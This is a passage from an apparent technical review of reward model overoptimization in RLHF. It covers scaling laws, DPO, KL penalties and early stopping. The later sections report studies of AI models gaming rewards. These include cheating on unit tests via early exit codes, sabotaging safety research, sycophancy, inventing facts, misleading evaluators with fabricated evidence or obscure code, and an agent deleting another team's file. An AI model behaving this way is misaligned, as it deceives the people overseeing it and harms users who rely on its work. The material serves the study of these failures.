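The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is always $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to 0 at 55 nats. Training can easily go that far, since the most heavily optimized summarization policy reached 250 nats.

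Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data and did not derive them from theory. The law for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which keeps the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested its best-of-n law more stringently than its reinforcement learning law. It chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula then predicted gold scores well in a new experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, the paper had already used all the data to choose the formula, so it could only fit the curve to the early part of each run and check it against the rest. It found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rise roughly in proportion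 to $d$.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise in the gold score, and the same later fall. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. On that plot, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores at first, but it peaked at a higher gold score. OpenAI reports that in its own work, including summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats of KL divergence before the true reward began to fall.

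### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Because the formula for the peak's position has $\beta$ in an exponent, a modest reduction in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. In the illustration above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

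More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over them, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Surprisingly, larger reward models did not need much less data to cross the threshold. Gao and colleagues mention that other results at OpenAI contradict this, so it may be peculiar to their setup.

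They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The more capable policy therefore did not appear to exploit the reward model sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a later experiment gave mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories, with language models judging pairs of stories as the proxy. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached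 higher gold ratings across all four sizes.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

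### Reading the coefficients as kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues connect their laws to Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect. As shown earlier, when errors are independent and normal, the regressional effect makes the gold curve less steep but never turns it downward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ to this effect.

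The decline needs another explanation. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes $\beta$ mostly to the extremal effect, as when answers grow so long that length no longer indicates quality. If this is right, $\beta$ falls with reward model size because larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data. The causal effect would look much like the regressional one in these experiments. The adversarial effect was not expected to appear, because the models tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the paper cautions that the laws may break down for models that can.

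This reading is plausible, but a good fit to $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ doesn't distinguish it from other explanations. As shown earlier, normally distributed errors that vary more among bad responses also make true reward rise and then fall, without any failure outside the training data. Best-of-n chooses only among responses that the starting policy wrote, so any extremal effect there must come from rare responses, not new kinds of response.

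The law for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction about repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels. Suppose the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and each round starts the curve afresh with the same coefficients. Each round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and together they gain

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

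Relabeling therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. In the illustration with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds raise the gold score at 7.4 nats from 1.36 to 3.24. The peak moves to 118 nats and becomes four times as high. These gains can't continue indefinitely, since the formula would allow any gold score given enough rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. They did not test the prediction, but other researchers have since experimented with repeated relabeling.

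### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. It starts from the policy that ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ would produce:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta}$$

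Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$U(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

so every policy implies a reward for which it would be optimal. In the usual loss for reward models, which depends only on score differences, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

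where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the chosen response 100 times as likely while leaving the rejected one unchanged corresponds to a predicted preference of 61%. Training needs no sampling and no reinforcement learning. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a PPO policy. The 2023 paper left open whether a slight decline late in another DPO run was a form of overoptimization.

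Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in log-probabilities. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$. They had no gold model, so in place of the true reward they used each policy's win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. The earlier DPO paper offers some support for using GPT-4 as the judge, since people agreed with it about DPO summaries 67% of the time and with one another 65% of the time.

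For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and with IPO its win rate fell little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their law for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as $d$ increases than it is for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning law.

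Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization in DPO to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. DPO neither queries a reward model nor samples new responses during training, so the problem can't come from a reward model scoring unfamiliar responses. The loss involves only the responses in the dataset, and many policies achieve the same loss while giving very different probabilities to all other responses. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons. The first response is preferred to the second in one comparison, the second is preferred to the first in the other, and the third appears in neither. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives almost all of its probability to the third.

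In a small artificial environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. For the summarization models, after controlling for model size, the accuracy of the implied reward in classifying comparisons had almost no relation to the win rate, so a developer tracking that accuracy would get little warning of a decline.

### How far a given amount of data can go

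Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain in true reward scales as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

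$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ is the square-root ceiling described above. $M$ also sets a limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can at most find the best of those $2pM$. The largest of $N$ normal draws grows as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so this limit grows as $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

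They also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses with one another takes at most $M$ comparisons and ranks them completely. About $p\sqrt{2M}$ of them suit the prompt, and the policy picks the best of those. When data are the constraint and $M$ is large, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about $\sqrt 2$, because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$.

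The law implies steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. With $p = 1$ and an ample KL budget, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 500 times as many allow 5.2. The law also suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, which grows by only about 0.7 nats when the data doubles.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and optimized by best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. They also reweighted the same draws to imitate training with a KL penalty. In some runs they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For each dataset they took the highest average gold score at any level of optimization, and fitted straight lines to these scores against four functions of $M$. The table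 shows how much of the variation each fit explains.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless, best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion, noiseless, reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

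The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it barely distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions are hard to distinguish over this range because a graph of one against the other departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise.

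The role of the KL budget is less certain. The search ended at 8.0 nats, while $\log M$ reached 12.6. If every response suited every prompt, the budget would have become the tighter limit at roughly 1,500 comparisons, yet the gains kept growing with more data. Either $p$ is small or real reward models stay well below the limit. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the growth may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They have yet to test the law with human labels or by training a policy.

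Their fits start at 600 comparisons and show no sudden improvement, which casts doubt on the threshold near 2,000. This may be because even their smallest proxy is a far more capable language model than most of those Gao and colleagues used.

### What a gold model leaves out

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization rely on synthetic judges, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. How well the measured curves apply to human judgment depends on how a gold model differs from people.

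The consistency of the labels may affect whether the curve turns down. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained instruction-following models on three kinds of labels. With labels from crowdworkers, or from 13 simulated annotators whose verdicts were randomly reversed a quarter of the time, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. With labels from GPT-4 under a single prompt, the win rate didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers' majority about as often as another crowdworker did, so high agreement on individual comparisons didn't guarantee a curve like the one from human labels.

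Gao and colleagues also used a perfectly consistent gold model, and its score still declined, so noisy labels aren't necessary for a decline. But their proxies were mostly much smaller than the gold model. With noisy human labels, the peak may come earlier than in their curves.

A gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues say their results might not transfer for this reason, since reward models tend to be correlated. If both models overrate the same kind of response, the gold score rises with the proxy score and the error goes undetected. In the experiments with story-writing policies, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family of models, so it may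 have shared their mistakes. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories by a highly rated policy began with the same line.

Even a gold model that predicted human labels perfectly would miss any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their riddle gives a small example. The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counts the pothole as the better answer.

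Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this difference on tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model based on votes from users of a public chatbot site. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests because that resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study. New evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program.

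After training, the evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely rose. For programs, the evaluators' error rate increased from 31% to 46%. A gold model trained on their verdicts would presumably have scored the higher approval as higher true reward.

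## Which flaws language models exploit in their rewards

The curves in the previous section show how much proxy reward a policy can gain without getting better. For chat models, researchers have traced much of this gain to a few habits, including writing long answers, agreeing with the user and inventing details. Models trained on automatic tests can also learn to cheat on them.

### Longer answers

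In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained through PPO came from longer responses. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons: general questions with human labels, technical questions with labels based on users' upvotes, and conversations with synthetic labels. PPO raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens for the general questions, from 203 to 257 for the technical ones and from 59 to 94 for the conversations.

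To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, they sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Improvement within bins made up 53% of the total gain for technical questions, 27% for conversations and only 2% for general questions. The rest came from responses getting longer. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share for general questions was 15%.

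Longer answers can of course be better answers. Singhal and colleagues therefore replaced the reward model with a formula that looks at nothing but length:

$$U = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Simulated annotators preferred the policies trained on token count alone to the initial supervised models 56% of the time for general questions, 59% for technical ones and 64% for conversations. For policies trained with the learned rewards, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, rewards learned from tens of thousands of comparisons improved the policies little more than a reward based only on token count.

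A preference for length among the simulated annotators could explain only part of this result. For general questions and conversations, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced even longer texts, but these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length through repetition, so it had to add description instead. Without the penalty, the policy's win rates in these two settings fell to 53% and 51%.

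Always picking the longer response would match only 56% to 63% of the labels, but the reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. Even after several passes over the data, the models gave both responses in most comparisons a nearly equal chance of being preferred. Their confident predictions were mostly about pairs where length could predict the label, and their confident mistakes were mostly about pairs in which the longer response had lost. They had learned little besides length, the easiest feature in the data, so a policy can raise its score on almost any prompt by writing more.

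### Two equally accurate reward models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether different reward models lead policies to exploit different flaws. They built two proxy reward models from small open models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained both on comparisons from the same pool, labeled with the average score of two 8-billion-parameter gold reward models. Qwen needed less data, so they trained it on 3,000 comparisons and Llama on 20,000. Both proxies then predicted 79.8% of new labels correctly.

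Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy, with a KL penalty and three runs for each of the four pairings. They expressed all rewards in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores, which makes gains in proxy reward U and gold reward V comparable. The share of the proxy gain that has no counterpart in gold reward is then

$$1 - \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta U}$$

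where $\Delta$ is the change since the start of training. After 600 steps, this share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies.

Gold reward mostly leveled off instead of collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run it peaked at step 370, and the share of the proxy gain not backed by gold reward grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The final policies diverged from their starting points by 112 to 261 nats, and the largest divergence was about the same as that of the summarizer that kept writing "thoght". But these policies wrote responses hundreds of tokens long, so they diverged by less than one nat per token, compared with about five for the summarizer, which may be why their responses stayed readable.

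To break down the unbacked gain, Wang and colleagues removed one behavior at a time from the responses and scored them again. Headings, bullet points and other formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but for at most 4% under the Llama proxy. The Llama proxy instead scored lists of external resources too highly, though these accounted for only about 5%. In a separate estimate, length accounted for 14% to 30%, even though the gold models scored the shorter response higher in 56% of the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues calculated shares of the entire reward gain, and Wang and colleagues only of the unbacked part, so the difference between their results doesn't show that length bias has faded since 2023.

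The formatting bias also appears in larger models from other groups. Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when the developers trained the models on preferences. It stayed flat in the last stage of training, which rewards checkable answers and uses no reward model.

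### Invented details and evasive answers

Formatting and length together explained at most half of the unbacked gain, so Wang and colleagues also tested what the policies claimed. They asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". A model that answers the second kind honestly says it can't verify the item.

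| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
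| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained on the Qwen proxy answered nearly everything and made up what they didn't know, while policies trained on the Llama proxy typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Testing this second group only on nonexistent laws would have suggested that training had made them more honest, even though one of them had almost stopped answering questions.

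The gold models, which supplied the labels, correctly scored honest admissions of uncertainty about one standard deviation above fabrications. But a small reward model has no way to verify that a law exists, and each proxy learned to reward something that often accompanies a good answer. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, scoring the starting policies' fabrications 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above their honest admissions. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence.

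It isn't always possible to predict from a proxy's scores before training which flaw the policy will exploit. The Llama proxy initially scored the Llama policy's inventions 0.56 standard deviations above its honest admissions, but training on this proxy reduced inventions from 95% to 30%. Presumably the evasive answers scored higher still. A developer who compared only inventions and admissions would have predicted the wrong behavior.

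These policies and proxies are tiny by current standards. A larger reward model stores more facts and would detect more fabricated claims, but it will also have to score claims that it can't check.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues measured it by adding a hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Before any reinforcement learning, among responses that gave either the right answer or the suggested one, the hint raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy.

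Both proxies scored responses that followed the hint about the same as responses that didn't, although the gold models scored those that followed it 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Because neither proxy gave extra reward for agreeing, training hardly changed the effect of the hint, which stayed within 9 points of its starting level. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under a reward that favors agreement.

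OpenAI appears to have used such a reward in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor the more agreeable response. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

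A small change in weights can reverse which answer the reward favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and user feedback scores it 2 points above. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training moves the policy toward flattery.

The checks before the release didn't stop it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that it had added to the reward, so they can't reveal that the signal favors the wrong behavior. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released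 it because of the users' response.

This is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would provide, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no weights or rates of sycophancy, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the later account but less specific.

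### Persuading the evaluator

A policy can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which training raised human approval much more than correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% after. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%.

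The trained question-answering model argued for its wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented quotations and statistics. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators could not easily follow it and relied on running a few tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easy to find.

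Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often, so PPO alone doesn't make a model misleading.

Much of this evidence has since come into question. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story the questions were about. The policy received fewer than 500 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this truncation removed information needed for the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Persuasive writing was therefore the main way to raise the score, since the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check answers against the story.

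Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with full stories instead of shortened ones, a newer model, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

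The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. But Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Their criticism is convincing for question answering, and it means that the original result provides little evidence about RLHF with a properly informed reward model. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether people would still be misled.

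The programming result holds up better, but Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that a 384-token limit on the programs may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun this experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that optimization improves accuracy if the reward model has the information to recognize a correct answer, and otherwise improves persuasion. The invented laws also fit this pattern.

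### Tests, rubrics and AI judges

Developers increasingly train on rewards that need no human comparisons. For programs, the reward may be 1 if the code passes a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a given input and checks the output. For mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with the known solution. For tasks without a checkable answer, another language model scores the response, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each earn points.

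An AI judge can share all the weaknesses of a reward model. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, the policy then trains on one model's approximation of human values and can learn to exploit that model's blind spots. A rubric makes the standard explicit but leaves things out. If a medical rubric gives a point for mentioning side effects, an answer can earn it by naming one the drug doesn't have, unless the judge recognizes the error.

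Tests don't have tastes or blind spots of this kind, but passing them is still only a proxy for being correct, because they cover a few of the possible inputs. Consider a program that gives the wrong output for 10% of inputs. It passes two randomly chosen tests with a probability of

$$0.9^2 = 81\%$$

and 34 tests with a probability of about 3%. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had roughly these proportions, with two tests in the reward and an average of 34 per problem in the measure of correctness. People in their pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program, and the reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

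More tests make accidental passes rarer but don't rule out deliberate shortcuts, such as the C compiler that looked up stored results. An agent that can edit files may also be able to rewrite the tests or change the program that reports the results. A chat model's response, by contrast, can't alter the reward model's code.

### When a model learns to cheat on tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else changes when a model learns such shortcuts. They taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on programming tests, for example through documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One shortcut was to end the program early with the exit code that signals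 success, before any test could fail.

The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never favored. When researchers had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misbehavior persisted when it worked as an agent.

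*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* interprets findings like these as a general strategy, in which a model learns to satisfy the evaluator instead of doing the task. This interpretation doesn't fit well with another result from the Anthropic study. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. Whether cheating leads to other misbehavior therefore seems to depend on whether the cheating breaks a rule. This may be because, in the text models learn from, people who break one rule often break others.

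The researchers gave the model knowledge of the shortcuts and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training teaches a model to cheat. It does show that a flawed reward can also damage a model's behavior outside the tasks that the reward scores.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from the two companies had the seven lowest rates, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

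Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than reward hacking in the sense used here. As Faisal describes it, it includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This could be a habit learned from a flawed reward, or carelessness.

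Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the standard prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. With no change in training, the rate fell to 8.5% under a prompt that listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

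The measured rate of cheating also depends on how it is detected. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs with the standard prompt, while an earlier audit had found it in 3.4%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search records of its tests for cheating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the rates found this way as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

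Even a perfect measurement of the difference between two models would not show what in their training caused it. One developer may have repaired its tests, penalized cheating directly or filtered examples of it out of the training data. A model may also cheat less because it can do the task honestly, as the stronger models in SpecBench could, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues could trace inventions and evasions to particular reward models because they changed the reward while keeping the starting policy and training method fixed. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, whose developers don't publish the rewards.

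## Limiting how far the policy is optimized

Developers often know that a reward has errors but not where they are. They can leave the reward unchanged and optimize it less by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, stopping training early, or picking at random among good options instead of always taking the best one. Each method keeps the policy near behavior that people have some reason to trust.

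### What a KL penalty does

As described for DPO, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ reweights the starting policy $\pi_0$ by an exponential of the proxy reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is again the normalizing constant. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the equation for U and substitute the result into the penalized objective. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

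$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the last KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. Weak responses make up 70% of the starting policy's output and have proxy and true rewards of 0. Good ones make up 29.9% and have proxy and true rewards of 1. Exploits make up the remaining 0.1%, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −2.

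| Penalty strength β | Weak | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward U | True reward V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 90.5% | 2.81 | −1.72 |

Weakening the penalty raises the true reward at first, to a peak of 0.55 when $\beta$ is about 0.7. Below that, the growing share of exploits lowers it. Reweighting multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to a good response by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. Good responses start out 299 times as common as exploits, so exploits outnumber them once $\beta$ drops below about 0.35.

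The proxy reward rises in every row, so it can't be used to decide where to stop. The best $\beta$ depends on how common the exploits are and how bad they are. If one response in 100,000 were an exploit, the best $\beta$ would be about a third, with a true reward of 0.86. If one in 1,000 were, the same $\beta$ would give a true reward of −0.69. Reading a sample of the starting policy's responses may not show which case applies, as with the rare exploits discussed earlier. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may achieve nothing.

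### Stopping early

In an idealized form of training, each step multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{0.1U}$ and rescales. After $t$ steps the total factor is $e^{0.1tU}$, the same factor that a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 10/t$ would produce. Stopping after 10, 20 or 40 steps therefore gives exactly the three optimized policies in the table. Real training is messier, but this equivalence fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did little more than early stopping.

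To stop early, a developer saves copies of the policy during training, has people or a stronger model judge samples from each, and keeps the best copy. In the example, a developer who checked every ten steps would keep the policy from step 10, which is close to the peak. The judgments are noisy, and a win rate measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to locate a flat peak. The judges must also look for the right problems. OpenAI, for instance, was not testing for sycophancy before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

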